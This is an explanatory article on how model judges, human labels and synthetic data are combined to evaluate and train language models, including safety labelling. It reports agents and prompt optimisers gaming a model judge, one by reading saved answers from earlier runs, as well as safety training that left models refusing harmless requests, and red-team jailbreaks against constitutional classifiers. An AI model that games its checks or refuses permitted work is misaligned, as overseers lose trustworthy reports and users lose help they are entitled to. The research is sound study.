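Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from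 errors in the answer key, but much of it probably comes from similar training data. A unanimous answer from a panel of models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

Model judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to various models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave itself one about 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. These models are long out of date and the samples were small, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it in today's judges. Using a judge from another company stops a model from grading its own writing, but it doesn't remove the errors that the two models share.

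### Judges that steer a model

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using a judge's feedback and used a program to count how many of the user's requirements the answers met.

| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 84% |
| From a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
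| A perfect list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

Further rounds of feedback from the uninformed judge made the answers even worse. Hiding the whole task from a judge is unusual, but the answers suffered nearly as much when the judge could see the user's request but not the specific requirements. In practice, this happens when a developer's rules are in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive. The researchers recorded 83 detailed predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Only 32 were fully met, so the measured effects are more trustworthy than the theory behind them.

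*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to earn higher scores from a model judge. Most of them reviewed contracts. In one case, a software bug had labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. When the reviewing agent reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

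The optimiser also found weaknesses without being directed to them. When it added phrases the judge rated highly to the agent's explanations, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the agent was no better at finding defects. In another set of tests, agents scored 100 per cent by reading saved answers from earlier runs, but 68.1 per cent once they lost access to the files. Wahi caught this because one question had a faulty answer that no agent would give if it had solved the question itself.

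In a software-rating task, four rounds of rewriting the model judge's instructions with clearer definitions and stricter rules left its exact agreement with the reference scores between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent, no higher than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9 per cent. However, senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of this improvement may be closer agreement with another model.

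Wahi addresses this by treating the model judge's output as advisory and letting fixed checks override it. These checks include a separate set of test cases and a limit on how much each rewrite can change. They can't establish whether a legal interpretation is right, so the developer still needs a reliable answer from elsewhere.

### Which claims still need a person

If a program can check a claim directly, it should do so, as with arithmetic, code tests and machine-checked proofs. Adding a verdict from a person or model only adds errors. People are still useful for deciding what to test, because in Wen's experiment the programs that passed two easy tests were often wrong.

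For claims that can be checked against a source, a model that has the source is now a better default than a crowdworker who doesn't. The model works best alongside a simple rule-based checker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways to trace the numbers in AI-written papers back to the underlying results. A rule-based checker confirmed only about half of the traceable numbers. A model recognised 97 per cent of them, but about one in nine of the numbers it accepted was not traceable. When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. People can then concentrate on the numbers that the checker can't confirm.

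People may also be more willing than models to reach a verdict. In *GRACE* (2026), a model and a group of graduate students checked the same 29 scientific claims. The model declined to decide on 13 and rejected 6, while the students declined on 1 and rejected 17. Nobody had established the right answers, so the students may have been better judges or just more confident. Neither kind of check shows that the source is true. For example, a judge given the tourist brochure would correctly report that it supports the Great Wall claim.

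Expert judgement remains necessary where sources conflict or don't settle the question, and where someone has to decide what counts as good enough. One expert is often not enough. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) had pairs of graduates judge whether claims in their own field were factual. In the arts and humanities, the pairs gave the same verdict 73 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 71 per cent of the time by chance, because they called most claims factual. One graduate's label would therefore be weak evidence of which claims were false.

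Careful expert judgement is also slow. Each *EuroExec* grader needed about five hours to assess six answers to one problem, so experts can't label training data in bulk this carefully. But they can write the criteria and produce a small set of trusted labels, which developers can use to measure and correct the errors of a cheaper model judge.

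## How many human labels are needed to correct model labels

A small set of trusted labels can correct a much larger set of model labels, because a model judge's bias creates a measurable gap between its labels and the correct ones. A few hundred human labels are often enough to measure this gap. The number depends mainly on how closely the model's labels match the human ones. It also depends on whether the developer wants to evaluate a model or train one, because the best-understood methods work only for evaluation.

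### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. A model judge rates 10,000 answers and calls 80 per cent of them correct. People and the judge then both label 200 more answers, drawn at random from the same source, which form the anchor set. People call 70 per cent of the anchors correct and the judge calls 78 per cent correct. The judge is about 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

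80% + (70% − 78%) = 72%

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and it comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In general,

estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label) on the anchor set

The same sum can be rearranged as 70% + (80% − 78%), where the term in parentheses is the judge's contribution. The judge approved a slightly smaller share of the anchors than of the other answers, so the anchors were probably a little harder than usual. The method adds two points to the human figure to correct for this chance difference.

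The developer doesn't need to know how the judge works or why it errs, but the anchors must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as those being evaluated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the corrected estimate can otherwise be wrong. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and half of the answers are correct, it approves 60 per cent. Suppose the developer reuses an old anchor set in which 75 per cent of the answers are correct. The judge approves 75 per cent of those too, so the method finds no error to correct and leaves the estimate at 60 per cent instead of 50.

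Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction that uses the judge's two acceptance rates:

true share = (share the judge approves − share of wrong answers it accepts) / J

Here J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The same quantity determines whether a flawed grader improves a model in reinforcement learning. In the example, the formula gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50 per cent, the correct figure. It works as long as the judge's acceptance rates are the same in both sets, but dividing by a small J makes the estimate very noisy.

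### What the model labels save

A poor judge could make the estimate worse than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a weight λ that sets how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average on anchors + λ × (model average on all other answers − model average on anchors)

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is the original one. To find the best weight, let V be the variance of one human label, W the variance of one model label and C their covariance. If model labels are unlimited, the model's overall average has no random error left, and all the uncertainty comes from the n anchors:

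variance = (V − 2λC + λ²W) / n

This is smallest when λ = C/W, where it equals (V − C²/W) / n. The squared correlation between human and model labels is r² = C²/(VW), so

variance = V(1 − r²) / n

Human labels alone would have a variance of V/n. Using the judge therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1/0.51, or 1.96, so 200 anchors are equivalent to 392 human labels. The factor is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

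Suppose the judge in the example wrongly approves 20 of the 200 anchors and wrongly rejects 4. The correlation is then about 0.71 and the best weight is 0.78, which moves the estimate from 72 to 71.6 per cent. To reduce the margin of error to 3 points, the developer would need about 900 human labels without the judge, or 450 with it. The developer would need about 450 whether the dataset had 100,000 answers or 100 million, so anchors can be a tiny share of a large dataset. But a developer who wants a separate estimate for each language or demographic group needs about 450 anchors for each.

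High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are correct, and a judge approves 90 per cent of answers at random. It agrees with people 82 per cent of the time and has no overall bias, but its correlation with their labels is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if the square of this correlation, r², is at least 0.4, and never if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software also won't report a correction based on fewer than 15 human labels.

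Adding more model judges doesn't raise the correlation with human labels much, because the judges' errors are correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models estimated the spread of people's labels about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 human labels per item.

### Why the saving is at most double for the best models

Developers most want to evaluate their newest model, which may be better than any available judge. The judge can then rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge marks each model wrong only on its extra correct answers. It gives A 95 points and B 90, although B is better.

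Anchors can correct this, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the saving in human labels is limited. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can do better than doubling the number of human labels, however many model labels there are. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict.
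- The developer draws the anchors at random.
- The judge's verdicts match the ground truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct.
- The correction treats the judge as a black box, with no prior knowledge of its error rates.

Part of the proof shows that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is already the most precise unbiased method in this setting. What remains is to show that r² cannot exceed one half. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct. Replace each verdict with p, the share of answers given that verdict that really are correct. When p is used as a prediction, its average squared error is p(1 − p). A person who guessed "correct" with probability p would be wrong 2p(1 − p) of the time, so the squared error is half of this error rate, E. The variance of the true labels is b(1 − b), and r² is the share of that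 variance the predictions explain:

r² = 1 − (E/2) / (b(1 − b))

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, E is at least 1 − b. Substituting this gives

r² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

so the saving 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2b, which can't exceed 2. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is 1.6.

For example, if a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, a judge that is no more accurate makes at least five mistakes. Even if it flags all five wrong answers, it also flags at least five correct ones, so at least half of the answers it flags are correct.

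In experiments with the leading models of 2024, the saving in human labels was usually below the limit of a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, where the theorem doesn't apply because the judge is the stronger model. On the chatbot test MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly.

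Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they evaluate. Lee and colleagues tested seven newer judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, using their own correction method, which does not give less weight to a poor judge's labels. None of the judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, made the estimate more precise than it was with human labels alone. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that is easier to judge.

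The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. This may be the case when the judge has the source document or a test suite. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four.

Other methods reduce the number of human labels needed further by making assumptions about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the anchors to work out a plausible range for the judge's error rates and rules out estimates that would require rates outside it. This introduces some bias but reduces noise, which is worthwhile when human labels are scarce. The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods.

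### What comparisons alone cannot show

Many judges compare two answers instead of marking one right or wrong, and they often prefer longer or more elaborate answers. A common remedy is to add this preference to the statistical model and estimate it from the judge's choices. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) proved that this cannot work without further information.

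Their model extends the formula behind reward models. Each answer has an unknown quality q, and x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. The number c is how much the judge likes elaboration for its own sake. Leaving aside the order of the answers, the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B are

(q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

Now add any number d to the quality of every elaborate answer, and subtract d from c:

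(q_A + d·x_A) − (q_B + d·x_B) + (c − d)(x_A − x_B) = (q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

The terms in d cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Suppose a plain answer has quality 3, an elaborate one has quality 2, and the judge adds 2 for elaboration. The judge behaves as it would if the elaborate answer had quality 4 and it added nothing for elaboration. The plain answer is better in the first case and worse in the second, but the two cases cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons. The algebra is the same if people make the comparisons.

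Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of answers. The model fitted the judge's choices equally well for every value of c they tried, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Software still produces a "debiased" score, but only because quality and elaboration are assumed in advance to be unrelated.

The correction assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality, which is sometimes true. In one test, judges had to find the best five answers in sets of 30 built to meet that assumption. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking found 2.5 of the five on average and the corrected one found 4.1. But on a collection of news summaries where people rated longer summaries higher, the correction discarded real differences in quality, and the share of the best summaries found fell from 52 to 43 per cent.

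One remedy is for the developer to obtain a few trusted comparisons, called anchors, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original does. With five anchors, this rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. However, in sets where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34 per cent of the time with ten anchors and 59 per cent with 40.

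The other remedy needs no trusted labels. The developer writes the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and has the judge compare them. Both versions have the same quality, so q cancels and the judge's choices depend only on c and on which version comes first. Showing each pair in both orders separates these two effects. This works only if the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged, and only for a preference that the developer already suspects.

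*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why judges' preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to remove. A developer can swap the order of two answers without changing either, so ordinary comparisons can reveal this bias. Those comparisons can't show whether the judges' remaining preferences match people's. To check that, Cai and colleagues look for patterns shared by many judges, then use a small number of human comparisons to fit those patterns to human preferences. This can save many human labels if people's preferences resemble some mix of the judges'. If they don't, relying only on the judges' patterns leaves an error that more human labels can't remove, so the method can also give the human comparisons more weight.

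The strongest judges showed little preference for elaboration. Of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fitted value of c, 1.78, which would make it choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86 per cent of the time, ignoring the effect of order. The values for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.14 and 0.05, and both found all five best answers without correction. However, the researchers tested GPT-5.1 on only three sets of answers and Opus 4.8 on one. The results also cover only elaboration, so these models could have other biases.

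### Sending selected items to people

A developer can get more information from the same number of human labels by choosing which items people rate. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a model rates every item and people rate a sample. More of the human ratings go to the kinds of items where the model predicts people's ratings poorly.

The variance formula shows how far to take this. If the dataset consists of several groups of items, the best number of human labels for each group is proportional to

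group's share of the dataset × standard deviation of its human labels × √(1 − r²)

Suppose half of a dataset is arithmetic, where the judge's labels have a correlation of 0.95 with human labels, and half is personal advice, where the correlation is 0.3. If labels vary equally in both halves, about 75 per cent of the human labels should go to the advice. This works as well as an even split with about 25 per cent more labels.

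People must still check some of the items that look easy, because judges can all make the same mistake. The developer should sample every group at random and weight the results. If people label one in 100 easy items and one in ten hard ones, each easy label must count ten times as much as each hard one. Without these weights, the estimate would overrepresent the hard items.

The gains in practice have been useful but moderate. When Shen and colleagues grouped items by the judge's confidence, their method's mean squared error was up to about 30 per cent lower than the best alternative's, with the largest gains when human labels were few. Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Claude cut the number by more than half in only six subjects when judging the slightly weaker GPT-4, and GPT-4 cut it by less than half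 in every subject when judging Claude.

### From measuring to training

All of these methods are for evaluation. They correct an average or a ranking, and most leave the individual labels unchanged. In the opening example, the developer learns that about 72 per cent of the answers are correct, but 80 per cent of them are still labelled "correct" in the dataset. A model trained on those labels would learn the judge's mistakes. The developer could use the anchors to reject the dataset or choose a better judge, but can't tell from the formula which labels to change.

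Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply their method to fitting simple statistical models, such as linear and logistic regression. Their guarantees don't cover training a neural network with billions of weights, so the evidence for training has to come from experiments.

The best-known study, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. For each human-written example, GPT-3.5 wrote a synthetic one based on the same text. Ashok and May kept the total number of examples fixed, replaced a growing share of the human examples with synthetic ones, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

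On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90 per cent of the human examples made little difference to scores, but replacing the rest made them fall sharply. The table shows how closely the model's wording matched the human answers on the four question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
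| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

A small number of human examples prevented most of the drop in performance. In training sets of 5,000, replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the model. In one run on CoQA, the score rose from 19 to 43. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples, and when the researchers fine-tuned other models.

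The 125 examples may mostly have taught the model the habits of a particular dataset, such as how long its answers are. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, which would lower a score based on matching their wording. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the claim-checking models, which Ashok and May scored on accuracy, also got worse. But when they tested those models on a dataset outside the training mixture, performance declined steadily as the synthetic share rose, and a small human share had no special effect. A few human examples therefore help most when they come from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

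Even the "all synthetic" sets relied on people, because each GPT-3.5 prompt included three human examples from the same dataset. The researchers also kept every synthetic example. Better filtering might have reduced the fall, since Feng and colleagues got better results from well-filtered model summaries than from human ones.

#### The break-even price

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 17,671, or about 88 synthetic examples per human one. Human examples are therefore the cheaper way to get the same improvement if each costs less than 88 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May appear to have inverted the cost comparison for WANLI when they write that human annotation is more cost-effective if a synthetic example costs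 more than 73 times as much as a human one.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (mean) | Break-even price ratio (mean) | Break-even price ratio (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,155 | 6 | 1 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 87 | 30 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 88 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 1,410 | 185 |

At Lambert's rough prices for preference judgements, the ratio is over 100. Synthetic examples would then be better value on three of the four datasets, by both the mean and the median. Writing an example usually costs more than choosing between two, which would favour synthetic data further.

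These ratios are very uncertain. The researchers fitted a curve in which each doubling of the synthetic data adds the same amount to the score, then extended it to estimate how much synthetic data would match the gain from human data. Where the curve is nearly flat, even a small gain from human data corresponds to a very large number of synthetic examples. Ashok and May say not to take the largest figures literally, and suggest that human data may sometimes add something that synthetic data can't. WANLI's "human" examples are also only partly human-written, because GPT-3 drafted them before crowdworkers revised and labelled them.

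#### Later evidence

The models that generated the synthetic data in 2024 are far weaker than today's best, so the fall at 100 per cent synthetic data could be smaller now. Later studies have varied the synthetic share, but they used different tasks and methods, so they aren't direct replications.

Studies also differ on how much synthetic data it takes to do harm. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that fine-tuned models got gradually worse as the share of synthetic data rose, with some harm even at 10 per cent. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance stayed within 3 per cent of the baseline with up to 20 per cent synthetic data, but was 8 to 15 per cent worse beyond 30 per cent. In pretraining, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing synthetic data with web text worked better than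 synthetic data alone.

These studies support keeping some human data, but they don't establish that 2.5 per cent, or any other share, is enough in general. The fall at 100 per cent doesn't show model collapse either, because Ashok and May trained each model only once. A developer can settle the question for a particular task by training with and without a few hundred human examples, which costs little at this scale.

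### Anchors only have to be trustworthy

The formulas for correcting model labels require anchors that the developer has good reason to treat as the ground truth, but a person doesn't have to write them. For a coding task, they could come from a thorough test suite, and for a medical image, from a biopsy. Xu and colleagues propose a method for deciding when to correct a judge in which a stronger model can supply the anchors, and 40 of them cost about $0.14.

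Human labels can also be unreliable for correcting model labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model being evaluated, their labels need correcting too, and can at most double the effective number of true labels. Collecting more human labels doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share.

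If a stronger model serves as the anchor, someone has to check its reliability against a test, a measurement or careful human judgement. When the labels record what a group of people prefers or finds offensive, the group's own answers are the ground truth, so the anchors have to come from its members.

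## Safety labels from crowds, experts and models

A safety label depends on both the facts and the rule chosen for applying them. Chemistry determines whether a recipe would produce a poison, but the developer must decide whether an assistant may explain how that poison killed a character in a novel. A labeller who knows the chemistry can still give the wrong label if the rule is missing or vague.

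### What safety labelling produces

Safety labelling starts with a written policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that OpenAI used for research. Its content policy sorts requests into categories of harm (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and its behaviour policy specifies how the model should respond to each kind of request. Someone who asks for help with a crime gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who wants to hurt themselves gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress but gives no methods. The model complies with a request to summarise an article about suicide rates.

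The developer then needs prompts labelled by category, answers labelled as following or breaking the policy, and examples of refusing and complying well. Some of the prompts should look dangerous but be harmless, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", because a model trained on too few such prompts learns to refuse harmless requests. Developers use similar data to train filters, which are separate models that detect and block harmful conversations.

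In the best-documented recent methods, people write the policy and models write most of the rest.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues split their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer, and the reward for the answer is

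reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For example, an apology might have a weight of 1 and judgmental language a weight of −2. A polite refusal with a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and a 0.05 probability of containing judgmental language would then gain 0.8. If the refusal also lectured the user, raising the second probability to 0.8, it would lose 0.7. The researchers fitted the real weights so that ideal answers ranked above flawed ones, and flawed ones above those with prohibited content.

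The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. A model wrote the answers used to fit the weights, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For comparison, the team trained another model on safety labels from annotators with months of experience in similar work, who rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged answers from the trained models without knowing which model had written them.

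| Training data | Answers free of prohibited content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the first two percentages, and it stays low if either is low. It counts a needless refusal as heavily as a harmful answer, so the model with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human labels. The model trained with rules gave 2.7 points more harmful answers than the one trained on human labels, and 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. The rules are better unless a point of harmful answers is more than 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals. Setting the ratio below 4.5 may be reasonable for rude jokes, but few people would accept it for weapons. On 790 unsafe prompts from real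 users, an automatic check found prohibited content in 4.0 per cent of the rule-trained model's answers and 0.2 per cent of those from the model trained on human labels.

The human labels made the model overcautious partly because of how OpenAI collected them. The first model trained on them refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model's training data contained little evidence that refusing was wrong. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again. The table shows this corrected version. Clearer instructions might have closed more of the gap. But the team discovered the problem only after a full training run, and changing a dataset takes much longer than changing a written rule.

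### Teaching the model the policy

With rule-based rewards, the policy determines the scores, but the model being trained is never shown it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the policy's text. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and gives it the relevant part of the policy before each prompt. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer, and a judge model that is also given the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning with the same judge.

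People write the policy but don't write or label any of the answers. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) better than GPT-4o and rival models did, and refused fewer harmless requests.

An outside study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), found that this training can leave old behaviour in place. The study used larger reasoning models to train six small ones with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often to prompts they answered safely on most of eight attempts. The training tended to have changed the model's internal state least for the unsafe answers. Choosing the answer with the greatest change reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three benchmarks.

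These models are much smaller than o1, so the leading models may retain less. The study also used the same safety classifier to filter the training data, compute the reward and judge the results, so its findings need to be checked independently, such as against human labels on a sample of answers.

OpenAI did use such a check for a later method, which trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can instead of choosing between refusing and complying. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), outside reviewers applied their own values rather than OpenAI's policy, and their judgements were consistent with the automatic grader's.

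### Filters trained on synthetic data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a constitution listing permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model trained only to be helpful then wrote requests and answers for each category, which were then translated, paraphrased and disguised. Nobody had to judge most of these examples, because the label came from the category the model had been asked to write for.

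People supplied the constitution, a pool of harmless text and the attacks used to test the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a fault that no labels, human or synthetic, would have revealed, because the software around the filter let through some text that the filter had already flagged.

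The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version, the first generation, cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

Attackers learned to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a filter that reads both together. A cheap first filter screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger filter instead of refusing them. In one version, about 10 per cent of traffic went to the second filter. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic and added about 1 per cent to computing costs. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody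 found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. But the result of such a test depends heavily on who does the attacking. The paid testers had not found a universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Relabelling old data

Models can also correct labels that people or keyword searches produced. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, built a filter at the company FutureAGI from public and private datasets covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. They found that many of the original labels depended on keywords and ignored context. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain and relabel each item, then checked samples of its changes.

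Gemini changed the labels on 10,079 of 48,218 texts (20.9 per cent), 9,738 of them from unsafe to safe. This pattern could arise because the old labels marked any use of an offensive word as unsafe, or because Gemini was too lenient. Published human verdicts on a few hundred randomly chosen changes could distinguish these explanations, which the counts alone cannot do. The researchers were more worried about missing violations in images, so there they kept every original unsafe label and let Gemini only add new ones.

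The 48,218 texts include the test set, so Protect's scores on text partly measure its agreement with Gemini. This makes its reported lead over rival filters less convincing.

| Method | People supplied | Models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Policy, 518 labelled answers, blind evaluation | Answers of varying quality, rewards |
| Deliberative alignment | Policy | Reasoning, answers, filtering, rewards |
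| Constitutional classifiers | Constitution, harmless text, attacks | Labelled harmful and harmless examples |
| Protect | Labelling guidelines, many original labels, sample checks | Revised labels and explanations |

### What specialists know

Mental health is the clearest case for expert labels, because a kind and fluent answer can still be bad for someone with delusions. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

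That level of agreement makes one clinician's label a weak standard. If clinicians were each right 85 per cent of the time, independently, two would agree on about 75 per cent of answers, and a majority of three would be right on 94 per cent. But clinicians may also disagree because they trained in different approaches to treatment, and then a vote only shows which approach is more common on the panel. The developer would need to have them discuss the disputed answers and write down a rule.

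In biology, greater knowledge is no longer a good reason to prefer human labellers to models. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult laboratory questions, expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. Specialists are still needed to decide which answers would significantly help an attacker, because that depends partly on practical experience and secret information that models have not seen. They can contribute this expertise without labelling many examples. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear weapons questions, and Anthropic used it to generate test prompts for a filter.

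Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a developer can't simply collect examples and send them to annotators. Specialist bodies such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation employ trained analysts to assess images, and share digital fingerprints of the confirmed ones. People are needed for this work because of their legal authority as much as their skill, and more capable models won't remove that need.

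### Languages with little data

Most safety research uses English, and models may miss insults and threats that depend on local politics or slang. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from social media. Three graduate students had labelled each comment by majority vote as sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful.

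No model met the standard for a "human-like" annotator, which included scoring at least 85 per cent on accuracy and on agreement with the human labels. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 score of 42 per cent when told to label as a politician. Some models changed their labels when the researchers changed only the identity in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mismatch of 31 per cent between answering as a journalist and as a non-journalist. Larger models were not reliably better. Many models gave explanations that closely resembled the human ones even when their labels were wrong.

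The results are weaker evidence about filters than they first appear, partly because the labels overlap. One comment calls for an official to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the country's cricket board. The students labelled it as violence, but it is also offensive. The models did better when the researchers reduced the number of categories, so some of their errors came from confusing kinds of hate, which a filter often doesn't need to distinguish. The newest models in the study, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind those of late 2026. A developer launching a Bangla product should still test its judge on labels from Bangla speakers, because a good score in English is weak evidence of how the judge will perform in Bangla.

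### Models that avoid harmful text

Safety training can make a model worse at safety labelling. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which models asked to explain why a comment was toxic often softened or left out the toxic words, the part a filter needed to learn from. Some models refused to write abusive examples, while others wrote aggressive or stereotyped ones, so the resulting datasets covered some kinds of abuse badly.

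A model's training also affects the labels it gives. In one study from the survey, models tuned only to follow instructions labelled too little text as abusive, while models that had also been through preference training, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so averaging several runs would not remove the error.

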